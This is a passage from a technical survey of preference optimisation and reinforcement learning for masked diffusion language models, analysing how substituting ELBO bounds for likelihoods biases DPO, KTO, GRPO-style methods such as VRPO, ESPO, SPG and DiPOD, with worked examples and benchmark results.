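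The preference score s is positive when training has raised the ELBO of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one.

Using the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood introduces two errors. The first is sampling noise in s, because each ELBO is estimated from a few randomly masked copies of the answer. The second is the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood it bounds from below. Taking more samples reduces the noise but not the gap.

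### How noise turns into bias

The estimate of s is correct on average, but the loss computed from it is too high on average because −log σ is convex. Suppose the exact ELBOs give a preference score of 1, while the estimate is 3 or −1 with equal probability. The loss is 0.049 at 3 and 1.313 at −1, so the mean loss is 0.681, compared with 0.313 at the correct score of 1.

The noise also biases the size of the gradient. DPO's gradient for a pair is proportional to σ(−s), which is 0.269 at the correct value but averages 0.389 over the two estimates. If the correct value is −1 and the estimates are 1 and −3, σ(−s) averages 0.611 instead of 0.731. Noise of this kind makes the gradient too large on average for pairs with a positive preference score and too small for pairs with a negative one. Training on more pairs averages out the random errors but not these biases. Averaging several estimates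 for the same pair helps. In the first example, averaging four independent estimates before applying the sigmoid reduces the mean loss to 0.408.

### A difference of two lower bounds

Write g(y) for the gap, so that log π(y) = B(y) + g(y). Subtracting the reference model's ELBO from the policy's gives

$$B_{\pi}(y) - B_{\text{ref}}(y) = \big[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] - \big[g_{\pi}(y) - g_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

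Both gaps are zero or positive, but their difference can have either sign. The ELBO log-ratio can therefore lie above or below the true one. Take the preferred answer from the earlier DPO example, with a log-likelihood of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model:

| Policy's gap | Reference model's gap | ELBO log-ratio | True log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
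| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

If the rejected answer's log-ratio of −1 has no error, DPO uses a difference of −1 in the second row and 7 in the third, instead of 3.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the gaps cancel exactly. They also cancel later if training changes the gap by the same amount for both answers in a pair. Otherwise the error remains, and no term in the loss limits it.

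The loss can even fall while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the rejected answer is the earlier two-token text AB, which the network writes with probability 0.4 in one filling order and 0.1 in the other. If training changes these probabilities to 0.49 and 0.01, their average is still 0.25, so a random-order sampler writes AB just as often as before. But the ELBO falls from −1.609 to −2.659, which lowers the loss. For a preferred answer, the ELBO can likewise rise without any change in the likelihood, but only until the two orders give the answer equal probability. After that, the ELBO can rise further only if the likelihood does.

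Lower bounds are therefore better suited to raising likelihoods than to lowering them, and DPO does both. *SPG* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a two-token example. A logarithm is steepest near zero, so lowering an ELBO mostly reduces whichever probability is already smaller and widens the gap between orders. *SPG* recommends an upper bound for answers whose likelihood should fall.

Using the bound also weakens the guarantee about DPO's optimum, which relies on log-probabilities from a distribution that sums to 1. The values e^(B(y)) sum to less than 1 if any answer has a positive gap. Training can still use these values to fit the human preference odds, but the sampler may produce the answers in different proportions.

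### Diffusion-DPO, the forerunner for images

Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024) applies DPO to image generators that turn noise into an image over T small denoising steps. The likelihood of an image is an integral over all the denoising paths that could produce it, which is intractable to compute, but the log-probability of one complete path is a sum of T simple terms. Diffusion-DPO therefore defines its reward on paths, and the expression inside the sigmoid is an average of log-ratios over the paths that end in a given image.

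The derivation then takes three steps to reach something a program can compute:

- It moves the average from inside −log σ to outside. The function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the new loss is at least as large as the old one.
- It replaces the paths. The correct ones would come from the model's own distribution over paths given the finished image, which is intractable. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) writes out this step as an approximation that uses the forward process instead, which simply adds noise to the image.
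- It replaces the sum over T steps with one randomly chosen step, multiplied by T. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives this as a second use of Jensen's inequality, which raises the loss again.

Each denoising step is Gaussian, so the loss reduces to a comparison of squared errors. Training rewards the policy for denoising the preferred image more accurately than the reference model does, and the rejected image less accurately.

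Both uses of Jensen's inequality rely on the curvature that causes the bias above. Suppose two timesteps of the same pair give preference scores of 3 and −1. Diffusion-DPO averages the losses at the two timesteps, which gives 0.681. This is an upper bound on the loss from averaging the scores first, which is 0.313. Diffusion-DPO minimizes the upper bound because training on it needs only one timestep per pair.

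*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes the result as an upper bound on the loss over trajectories, which is weaker than a bound on the DPO loss for the images themselves. The log-ratio averaged over noised paths equals the difference between the two models' ELBOs, so the gap between ELBO and log-likelihood also affects this loss and can raise or lower it.

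### VRPO and LLaDA 1.5

For text, the main reference is Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*. Their method, Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), keeps the average inside the sigmoid and tries to make it accurate. They prove that the variance of the estimated preference score ŝ controls the errors that come from sampling:

$$\text{bias of the loss} \le \mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}\,\big], \qquad \text{added variance per pair} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})\big]$$

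The proof uses the fact that the slope of log σ lies between 0 and 1, so an error in the preference score can't cause a larger error in the loss. The bound is loose. In the example with estimates of 3 and −1, the standard deviation is 2 but the actual bias is 0.368. Still, the bound shows that reducing one variance limits both errors. A similar theorem for the gradient also involves the variance of the preference score's gradient.

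VRPO reduces the variance in three ways. First, it draws eight masked copies of each answer, because the variance of an ELBO estimate is inversely proportional to the number of copies. Second, it gives each copy its own timestep (masking rate), because eight masks at a single timestep would average out the randomness of the masks but not that of the timestep. Third, it uses the same timesteps and masks for the policy and the reference model. The two networks are similar, so a mask that makes an answer hard for one to restore usually makes it hard for the other, and most of the noise cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If both estimates had a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.99, their difference would have a variance of 2, compared with 200 if they were independent. Zhu and colleagues call this sharing of timesteps and masks antithetic sampling, but statisticians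 usually call it common random numbers.

They trained LLaDA 8B Instruct for one epoch on 350,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.2. About 35% of the data was creative writing, 18% questions about knowledge and 14% mathematics, while safety made up only a small portion. Training took around 405 hours of H100 time. Eight copies make each update about eight times as expensive, but the total was still under 0.5% of the cost of pretraining. The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, improved on all nine of the main benchmarks:

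| Benchmark | Tests | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 78.6 | 83.3 |
| Math | Competition mathematics | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| MBPP | Coding | 41.0 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 62.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat quality | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| AlignBench | Chat quality in Chinese | 5.4 | 5.9 |
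| MTBench | Multi-turn chat | 7.2 | 7.3 |

The gains were small on a further set of general tests, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 37.0 to 35.7. Some of the gains may have come from the data rather than the preference loss, because the team had replaced some preferred answers with outputs from stronger language models. The ablations vary only the sampling, so they can't separate the effect of the data from that of the loss.

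The ablations do test the theory about noise:

| Timesteps × masks per timestep | Shared masks | Variance of ŝ | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
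| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

More copies and more timesteps reduce the variance as predicted, and the benchmark scores mostly improve as well. In the last row, without shared masks, the variance is about a thousand times higher, yet GSM8K falls by less than a point and Arena-Hard reaches its best value. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be because independent masks expose the model to more varied data.

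The form of the gradient offers a simpler explanation. The preference score ŝ only sets each pair's weight, σ(−ŝ), which is always positive, so even a badly wrong estimate gives an update that raises the preferred answer's ELBO and lowers the rejected one's. The measured variance of the gradient rises only from 2.5 to 10.6. The weight still matters because it shrinks the updates on pairs DPO has already learned, and because the reference model affects training only through it. Benchmark scores might not show that the anchor to the reference model has become unreliable.

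*DIFFA-2* (2026) also uses VRPO, with four samples and shared masks, to train a diffusion language model for audio understanding.

### Is the gap negligible?

VRPO's theorem compares the estimated loss with the loss at the exact ELBOs, so it covers sampling noise but not the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. With unlimited samples, both of its bounds would shrink to zero, but the gap would remain. Zhu and colleagues argue informally that the gap can be ignored because the ELBO differs negligibly from the log-likelihood for a well-trained model in continuous time, and because DPO's symmetric form and the smoothness of the sigmoid reduce any remaining difference.

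The argument about well-trained models holds for a network that has learned the data perfectly, because all filling orders would then agree and the gap would be zero. Continuous time means revealing tokens in ever smaller steps. This avoids the errors from filling several positions at once, but a real network's filling orders can still disagree, as they do in the two-token example. Preference training also optimises a different objective from pretraining, so a gap that was small beforehand may not stay small.

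Exact likelihoods computed by Turok and colleagues suggest that the ELBO's error is not small for LLaDA. On the Lambada text corpus, the model's perplexity is 39.04 by the ELBO and 36.00 by the exact method, a difference of 0.081 per token in log-likelihood. Over a 200-token answer, this would add up to about 16, which becomes about 3 in the preference score at β = 0.2. Among the multiple-choice tests described earlier, accuracy differed most on reading-comprehension questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, at 55.4% with the ELBO and 65.1% with exact left-to-right likelihoods. They left out tasks with answers much shorter than 18 tokens, where the filling order can make little difference. Preference data often contain answers much longer than that.

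These figures combine the effects of the gap and the change of sampler, and they concern a single model, so they don't measure how much of the gap remains after DPO subtracts the reference model's ELBO. The symmetry argument has some merit here, because one epoch with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ probably leaves the policy close to the reference model, and most of the gap may then cancel. But if even a tenth of the 3 above remained, it would shift the preference score by 0.3, which was the entire score in the earlier DPO example.

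Zhu and colleagues measured variances but not biases, which they describe as difficult to measure. To check the biases directly, one could use the exact method to compute the log-ratios of LLaDA 1.5 to LLaDA on held-out pairs, under the sampler that users run, and count how often the ELBO version has the wrong sign.

Using the ELBO in place of the likelihood is more worrying in reinforcement learning, which usually moves the policy further. *DiPOD* (2026) tracks the exact gap between the two in a two-token model and finds that it grows during training. *GDSD* (2026) warns that bias from the ELBO can make training collapse.

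### Learning from single labels

KTO uses ratings of single answers, which companies often have instead of comparisons. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to diffusion models. The resulting method, ELBO-KTO, replaces the log-ratio of each answer with a difference of two ELBOs and uses VRPO's variance reductions.

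They also had to replace KTO's baseline, which estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Their baseline is the average ELBO log-ratio of the answers in the current training batch. This needs no extra computation, and they prove that it gives the lowest sampling variance of any baseline that is the same for the whole batch. It also removes any error that the answers share. For example, if the gap had lowered every ELBO log-ratio by 5, subtracting the average would undo it. But the baseline no longer measures how far the policy has drifted, because the average uses answers from the dataset rather than the policy's own outputs.

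For the evaluation, a language model (GPT-4o mini) compared the trained model's answers with those of LLaDA 8B Instruct, in both orders and with ties split equally. The table gives the win rates of several kinds of answers against the same model, in per cent:

| Answers compared with LLaDA 8B Instruct | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
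| Dataset's good answers | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Dataset's bad answers | 47.3 | 40.0 |

ELBO-KTO trained on about 13,500 examples from the first dataset and 61,100 pairs from the second, with each pair split into single answers. LLaDA 1.5 is not a fair comparison, because its 350,000 pairs came from elsewhere, while ELBO-KTO trained on data similar to the test. A second judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave ELBO-KTO 63.8% and 62.2%, so the effect doesn't depend on one judge, though both judges come from OpenAI and no people rated the answers. Other abilities hardly declined. GSM8K rose from 79.5 to 82.8, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 78.0 to 77.3.

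In experiments by Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2026), noise mattered more than in the VRPO ablations. Their workshop slides report win rates on kto-mix-14k of 57.0% with two samples, 62.5% with four and 65.9% with eight. With eight samples, using independent masks for the policy and the reference model reduced the win rate to 61.1%. Eight masks at a single timestep gave 66.0%, so spreading the samples over timesteps made no clear difference. Removing the batch baseline lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points.

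Jindal and colleagues also prove bounds on bias and variance. Like VRPO's, these bounds are relative to the loss computed with exact ELBOs, so they do not cover the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. They list the reliance on the ELBO as a limitation.

### One sample and 1.5 million pairs

At the largest scale, Bie and colleagues trained LLaDA2.0 with DPO on 1.5 million preference pairs covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, with β = 0.1. They estimated each ELBO from a single random sample, which takes less compute than averaging several. Without averaging inside the sigmoid, training minimises, in expectation, an upper bound on the ELBO version of the DPO loss, much as Diffusion-DPO does. The large dataset reduces the random error in the gradient but not the bias caused by the loss's curvature.

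VRPO's ablations suggest that a single masked copy can be enough to get much of the benefit. With one copy, the Arena-Hard score rose from 10.0 to 13.5, most of the full rise to 14.3. On Math and MBPP, however, the single-copy model scored slightly below the model before VRPO training. Bie and colleagues report scores only for the finished LLaDA2.0 models, so it is unclear how much the DPO stage contributed.

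LLaDA2.0's block design may help with the gap. The model generates one block of 32 tokens after another, so the chain rule is exact between blocks and the bound applies only within each block. Turok and colleagues measured small block-diffusion models on web text and found that the ELBO overstated perplexity by 5.1% with blocks of 4 tokens, 6.4% with 8 and 7.3% with 16. Shorter blocks therefore seem to make the ELBO more accurate, but they let the model generate fewer tokens in parallel.

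Another option is to run DPO on a different model. Many diffusion language models started out as autoregressive ones and kept the same architecture. In *AR-MAP*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train the autoregressive counterpart with ordinary DPO, where the likelihoods are exact, and add the resulting change in weights to the diffusion model. This change is tiny compared with the one that turned the autoregressive model into a diffusion model, so they multiply it by a factor. They choose the factor by trying several values and checking how often the merged model favours the preferred answer in a batch of pairs. The check still relies on masked estimates, but only to set this factor. On average over six benchmarks, the method did better than VRPO. DPO's guarantee about the optimum applies only to the autoregressive model, because adding the same weight change to a different network need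 not change its output probabilities in the same way.

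## Reinforcement learning with bounds on the likelihood

Reinforcement learning for diffusion language models needs a substitute for the probability ratios in PPO and GRPO. The first methods kept GRPO's ratio for each token and approximated the token probabilities in it. Later methods dropped the per-token ratios and used the ELBO of the whole answer.

### One pass over a blank answer

The simplest substitute comes from d1, a method published in 2025. It blanks out the whole answer, runs the network once, and reads off the probability of each token in the answer. Ou and colleagues call this a mean-field approximation because it treats the tokens as independent given the prompt. In the two-token example, the network's first predictions are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. The one-step estimate for AB is their product, 0.1, while a random-order sampler writes AB with probability 0.25.

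The estimate also can't distinguish consistent from inconsistent text. It can be as high for "she sell" as for "she sells", even if a sampler that fills in one word at a time would never write "she sell". *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Rojas, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the one-step estimate as efficient but severely biased.

### Why a piece of the ELBO is not a conditional probability

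UniGRPO and coupled-GRPO, also from 2025, take more of the context into account. The ELBO is a sum over positions, so they use each token's own term in place of its log-probability:

$$B^i(y) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbf{1}[y_t^i \text{ blank}]\,\log p_\theta(y^i \mid y_t, x)\right]$$

For AB, the term for A is the average of log 0.5 and log 0.5, or −0.693. The term for B is the average of log 0.2 (when A is blank too) and log 0.8 (when A is visible), or −0.916. They add up to the ELBO of −1.609.

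In an autoregressive model, a token's log-probability is computed from one context, the tokens to its left. The token's ELBO term averages log-probabilities over many contexts, including some that contain later tokens. The exponential of this average is a geometric mean of probabilities, and these means need not add up to 1 across the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary contains only A and B, and at the second position B has probability 0.2 in one context and 0.8 in another. The geometric means are √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 for B and √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 for A, which total 0.8. GRPO would therefore clip a ratio of values that are not probabilities.

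The bound holds only for the sum of the token terms. Clipping acts on each token separately, so it can remove some terms from the gradient and leave others, and the remaining gradient is then no longer the gradient of a bound. Ou and colleagues add that UniGRPO omits the factor 1/t, without which even the sum of the terms is not the ELBO.

### The ELBO of the whole answer

Ou and colleagues conclude that the whole answer should count as one action. Their method, ESPO (ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimisation), uses a single ratio per answer, where B is again the ELBO and L the number of tokens:

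$$\rho(y) = \exp\left(\frac{B_{\pi}(y) - B_{\text{old}}(y)}{L}\right)$$

The division by L, as in GSPO, keeps the ratio from becoming extreme.

To separate the choice of action from the choice of estimate, they trained four versions on Sudoku:

| | One-step estimate | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| One ratio per token | Hardly learns | Learns at first, then becomes unstable and collapses |
| One ratio per answer | Hardly learns | Learns quickly and reaches the highest reward |

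Both choices matter here, but the test covers one task, and the one-step estimate does better elsewhere. In the main experiments, d1 raised the Sudoku accuracy of Dream, another diffusion language model, from 8.5% to 61.7%, not far behind ESPO's 71.8%. For LLaDA the differences are much larger. These are its average accuracies over three output lengths, in per cent:

| Benchmark | LLaDA | d1 | ESPO |
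|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.2 | 86.0 |
| Countdown | 18.7 | 33.9 | 81.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 37.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| HumanEval | 37.8 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| MBPP | 37.8 | 36.5 | 45.4 |

In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target number. Gains are by far the largest on the puzzles. Ou and colleagues suggest that the base model's knowledge limits progress in mathematics and coding.

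Improving the ELBO estimate increases training time proportionally less in reinforcement learning than in DPO, because generating the rollouts takes most of the computation. Going from one random sample per answer to four lengthened a coding run by 61%, from 5.6 to 9.1 hours, whereas the same change would roughly quadruple VRPO's training time. On Sudoku, the model learned slowly with one sample and noticeably faster with two. On Countdown, the number of samples made little difference.

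Other groups have tried to reduce the computation and noise in the same estimate. Rojas and colleagues developed GDPO, which replaces part of the random sampling with fixed evaluation points. They prove that this lowers the variance when few evaluations are used, and GDPO beats d1's algorithm on most of their mathematics, reasoning and coding benchmarks.

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. Its method, EBPO (ELBO-based block-level policy optimization), gives the network both a damaged and a clean copy of the answer. An attention mask lets each damaged block use only the clean versions of earlier blocks, so a single forward pass scores every block at a given masking level. EBPO then adds up the differences between the new and old policies' block scores and clips the resulting ratio for the answer.

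### KL penalties built on the ELBO

The KL penalty also needs a substitute. Ou and colleagues put ELBO log-ratios into the three estimators k1, k2 and k3 and trained a model on Sudoku with each. With k3, the reward stayed low. With k1, it rose at first, then fluctuated sharply and fell to zero about midway through training. Learning was steady only with k2, which also reached the highest reward.

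k3 fails because it contains an exponential and whole-answer log-ratios are large. If the policy's ELBO for an answer is 20 below the reference model's, k3 is about 485 million, while k2 is 200. In their runs, both the k3 estimate and its gradient had occasional extreme spikes.

The k1 result is more interesting. With exact likelihoods, a k1 term in the loss would have no effect on average. With the ELBO, the gradient of the gap g remains:

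$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla B_{\pi}(y)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla g_{\pi}(y)\big]$$

A k1 penalty lowers the ELBO of the policy's own outputs, and by this formula it widens the gap on average. In the failed run, the estimated KL divergence fell below zero, which a true KL divergence cannot do. A widening gap would explain that. Reusing rollouts for several updates might also contribute, since those outputs no longer come from the current policy.

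The k2 penalty is stable, but it limits changes in the ELBO, not in the likelihood. If an answer's log-likelihood and the gap between it and the ELBO both grow by 5, the ELBO stays the same and the penalty is zero, although the policy now produces that answer 148 times as often. k2 is therefore guaranteed to have the correct gradient only when the gap is negligible.

### Raising a floor and lowering it

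ESPO uses the ELBO for both good and bad answers, so it has the same weakness as ELBO-based DPO. The ELBO is only a lower bound on the likelihood, so a bad answer's likelihood can stay the same or even rise when its ELBO falls.

Suppose AB is a bad answer with an advantage of −1, and an update changes its path probabilities from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.01. This happens, for example, if the network's opening prediction for A rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and its opening prediction for B falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The ELBO falls from −1.609 to −2.649, so the training objective improves by 1.04. But the true probability of AB rises from 0.25 to 0.255, so the model writes the bad answer slightly more often.

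The problem is hard to avoid in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Unless all the answers to a prompt score the same, some have negative advantages. If training skipped those answers, every weight would be positive and the ELBO would be a valid substitute for the log-likelihood. *SPG* tested this, and accuracy fell sharply.

### An upper bound for bad answers

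The remedy in *SPG* (sandwiched policy gradient) is to use a lower bound for good answers and an upper bound for bad ones. If U(y) is an evidence upper bound, a quantity that is never below the log-likelihood, the objective for a group of G answers is

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\left[\sum_{A_j \ge 0} A_j\, B(y_j) \;+\; \sum_{A_j < 0} A_j\, U(y_j)\right]$$

Multiplying an upper bound on the log-likelihood by a negative advantage turns it into a lower bound. Each term is therefore no greater than it would be with the exact log-likelihood, and the same is true of the sum.

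The upper bound comes from an inequality for averages of powers. If w is the probability of the text along one filling order, the true probability is the average of w over orders, and for any exponent γ ≥ 1

$$\log p(y) = \log \mathbb{E}[w] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \mathbb{E}\big[w^{\gamma}\big]$$

At γ = 1 the two sides are equal, and larger exponents give looser bounds. Computing the right-hand side exactly would still mean averaging over all filling orders, so SPG uses a formula that treats each position separately:

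$$\tilde U(y) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \sum_i \log\, \mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbf{1}[y_t^i \text{ blank}]\; p_\theta(y^i \mid y_t, x)^{\gamma}\right]$$

The proof that this is an upper bound requires an added constant, which SPG drops. The constant doesn't depend on the network, so dropping it doesn't change the gradient. For an answer of L tokens and T evenly spaced masking steps, the constant is about L² log T / γ. That is more than 200,000 with 256 tokens, 128 steps and γ = 1.5, and it grows without limit as T increases. Including the constant makes the bound too loose to be informative, but the formula SPG uses omits it and can therefore fall below the true log-likelihood.

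There are two further approximations. The logarithm is outside the average, so estimating the average from a few samples biases the result. SPG uses two samples per answer. To make training steadier, its best version also replaces the upper bound with an equal blend of the upper bound and the ELBO. Here is how these quantities respond to the change in AB:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
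| True log-likelihood | −1.386 | −1.366 |
| ELBO | −1.609 | −2.649 |
| Exact upper bound, γ = 1.5 | −1.300 | −1.153 |
| SPG's formula, γ = 1.5 | −1.300 | −1.255 |
| SPG's formula, γ = 1 | −1.386 | −1.467 |
| Equal blend of the ELBO and SPG's formula, γ = 1.5 | −1.455 | −1.952 |

The exact upper bound rises along with the likelihood, so training would correctly penalise the change. SPG's formula also rises at γ = 1.5, but at γ = 1 both it and the blend fall. SPG's main experiments use γ = 1 for Sudoku and mostly 1.5 elsewhere, so the practical method reduces the sign problem but doesn't remove it.

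SPG may help mainly by changing which probabilities training lowers first. Lowering the ELBO mostly reduces probabilities that are already small, but lowering SPG's formula with γ above 1 mostly reduces the larger ones. For B's probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the gradients are 2.5 and 0.625 with the ELBO, and 0.29 and 1.18 with SPG's formula at γ = 2.

### What SPG's experiments found

*SPG* reports experiments on LLaDA 8B Instruct with answers of up to 256 tokens. Accuracy rose from 16.8% to 70.7% on Countdown, from 27.7% to 94.0% on four-by-four Sudoku, from 77.2% to 86.1% on GSM8K and from 32.4% to 40.0% on MATH500. In the same set-up, a reimplementation of UniGRPO reached 43.0% on Countdown and 67.0% on Sudoku. The Sudoku prompts included three solved examples, and the test puzzles had solutions that never appeared in training. The figures for each trained model come from the checkpoint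 with the best test accuracy, so they are somewhat optimistic.

The ablations give a better idea of how much the choice of bound contributes. The table shows average accuracy over three output lengths, in per cent:

| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| SPG's upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
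| Blend | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Most of the improvement on the puzzles comes from learning from bad answers at all, even with the wrong bound. Replacing the ELBO with the blend adds 1 to 8 points. Using the upper bound for good answers as well lowered Countdown accuracy from 69.3% to 48.5%.

SPG also changes how tokens are masked, which had a larger effect on Countdown. It picks one block of the answer, leaves the earlier blocks clean, fully masks the later ones and masks random tokens within the chosen block, rather than masking tokens throughout the answer. The masked texts then resemble those the model processes during generation. This raised Countdown accuracy from 45.4% to 69.3% with SPG's upper bound, and from 62.8% to 69.9% with the blend. Switching from the ELBO to the blend gained only 2.8 points.

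SPG is also sensitive to γ on Sudoku. Raising γ from 1 to 2 cut accuracy from 90.0% to 55.2% with the blend, and from 86.1% to 29.3% with the upper bound alone. On the other three benchmarks, the blend gave nearly the same accuracy at every γ tested.

ESPO's results cast some doubt on the view that the sign problem is the main obstacle. ESPO uses the ELBO for bad answers, yet it reached 82.0% on Countdown, compared with 70.7% for SPG at the same output length. The two training set-ups differ in several ways, so this doesn't show that the ELBO is the better choice. Clipping and a k2 penalty may keep ELBO-based training from exploiting the gap, since both limit how far an answer's ELBO can move.

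### A valid objective and a wrong step

*A Variational Lens to RL in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) accepts that SPG fixes the most obvious flaw, but argues that a valid bound on the objective is not enough. Training follows gradients, and the gradient of a bound can point away from the gradient of the true objective, even if the bound and the objective have the same optimum.

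For the ELBO, the difference between the gradients is the gradient of the gap:

$$\nabla B_{\pi}(y) = \nabla \log \pi(y) - \nabla g_{\pi}(y)$$

The gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO can't be negative, so any point where it is zero is a minimum. If the gap is smooth, its gradient is also zero there, so the ELBO's gradient is reliable nearby. As training moves the policy away from such a point, the gap can grow and the ELBO's gradient becomes less accurate. Jiang and colleagues call this double drift.

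In the AB example, suppose training can adjust the log-odds of the network's four predictions independently. At the starting values, the gradients of the ELBO and the true log-likelihood have a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. After the change to path probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the similarity falls to 0.41.

*DiPOD* (diffusion policy optimization without drifting apart) therefore alternates between two kinds of step. The first is self-distillation, in which the model writes outputs and then trains to raise their ELBO. The second is an ordinary policy update. Self-distillation works because the average ELBO over outputs from the current policy splits into three parts:

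$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cur}}}\big[B_{\pi}(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cur}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{cur}}(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{cur}} \,\|\, \pi\big) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cur}}}\big[g_{\pi}(y)\big]$$

The first part is fixed. The maximum is therefore a model with the same output distribution as before and no gap.

The theorem in *DiPOD* supposes that each self-distillation step gets within ε of the best possible average ELBO. If the learning rate is small enough, every policy update then improves the expected reward, unless the true gradient is already of order √ε. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

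- The expected reward is a smooth function of the network's parameters.
- The error in the policy gradient is at most proportional to √ε whenever the average gap is at most ε. *DiPOD* proves this for FPO, which uses the ELBO for all answers, if advantages are bounded and the gap is smooth. For SPG, the proof also needs the upper bound to tighten along with the lower one, and it concerns the exact upper bound, which SPG only approximates.
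- The network can represent the current policy with no gap at all. In a masked diffusion model, this would require all filling orders to agree.
- Self-distillation leaves the output distribution unchanged. Otherwise it could lower the expected reward before the policy update raises it.

Running self-distillation to convergence before every update would take too much compute. The practical version, which the theorem doesn't cover, instead adds a small multiple of the ELBO's gradient, λ∇B, to the update for every output.

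The extra term, when combined with FPO and ignoring clipping, is equivalent to adding λ to every advantage. With λ = 0.05, advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 become +0.55 and −0.45. Adding a constant to all advantages has no average effect in a model with exact likelihoods, so here the average effect is entirely on the gap between the bound and the likelihood. The term narrows this gap because it is a k1 penalty with the sign reversed, and a k1 penalty would widen it.

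### How DiPOD performed

The two-token model in *DiPOD* has six parameters and starts with no gap. It is trained for 1,500 steps on exact averages, so there is no sampling noise. The gap still grows substantially under FPO and somewhat less under SPG. Adding DiPOD's term keeps the gap much smaller with either method.

The main experiments use LLaDA 8B Instruct with outputs of 256 tokens and no solved examples in the prompt. Accuracies are in per cent:

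| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.50 | 36.60 | 12.50 | 6.88 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.24 | 37.00 | 75.39 | 25.78 |
| SPG | 84.23 | 37.80 | 51.95 | 25.12 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.91 | 40.00 | 80.08 | 97.56 |

DiPOD's gains over SPG are large on the puzzles and small in mathematics, but the SPG baseline in this table is weak. In its original experiments, SPG scored 70.7% on Countdown, 86.1% on GSM8K and 40.0% on MATH500. Against those figures, DiPOD's advantage on Countdown shrinks from 28 points to 9, and its advantage in mathematics disappears. The Sudoku results cannot be compared this way because SPG's original prompts contained solved examples. With such examples, both methods solve nearly all the puzzles, and DiPOD reaches that level faster.

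Results at other output lengths are also less favourable. On Countdown, SPG with DiPOD scored 44.5% at 128 tokens and 55.5% at 512, compared with 68.8% and 70.3% for SPG alone. It also scored lower than SPG alone on Sudoku at both lengths.

Random variation may account for some of this. *DiPOD* reports that performance can differ substantially between random seeds, and that Sudoku runs tend to end near 25%, 40% or 100%. A single run that ends near 100% is therefore weak evidence of a 72-point improvement. The comparisons use the same seed for each method, which makes them repeatable but doesn't show how often DiPOD would outperform the others. Accuracy also depends heavily on λ. On Countdown, it was 55.5% at λ = 0.03, 80.1% at 0.05, 71.1% at 0.06 and 52.7% at 0.07. If DiPOD worked only by keeping the gap small, one might expect a wider range of λ values to work well. Running several seeds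 at each setting would help show whether the peak at 0.05 is due to chance.

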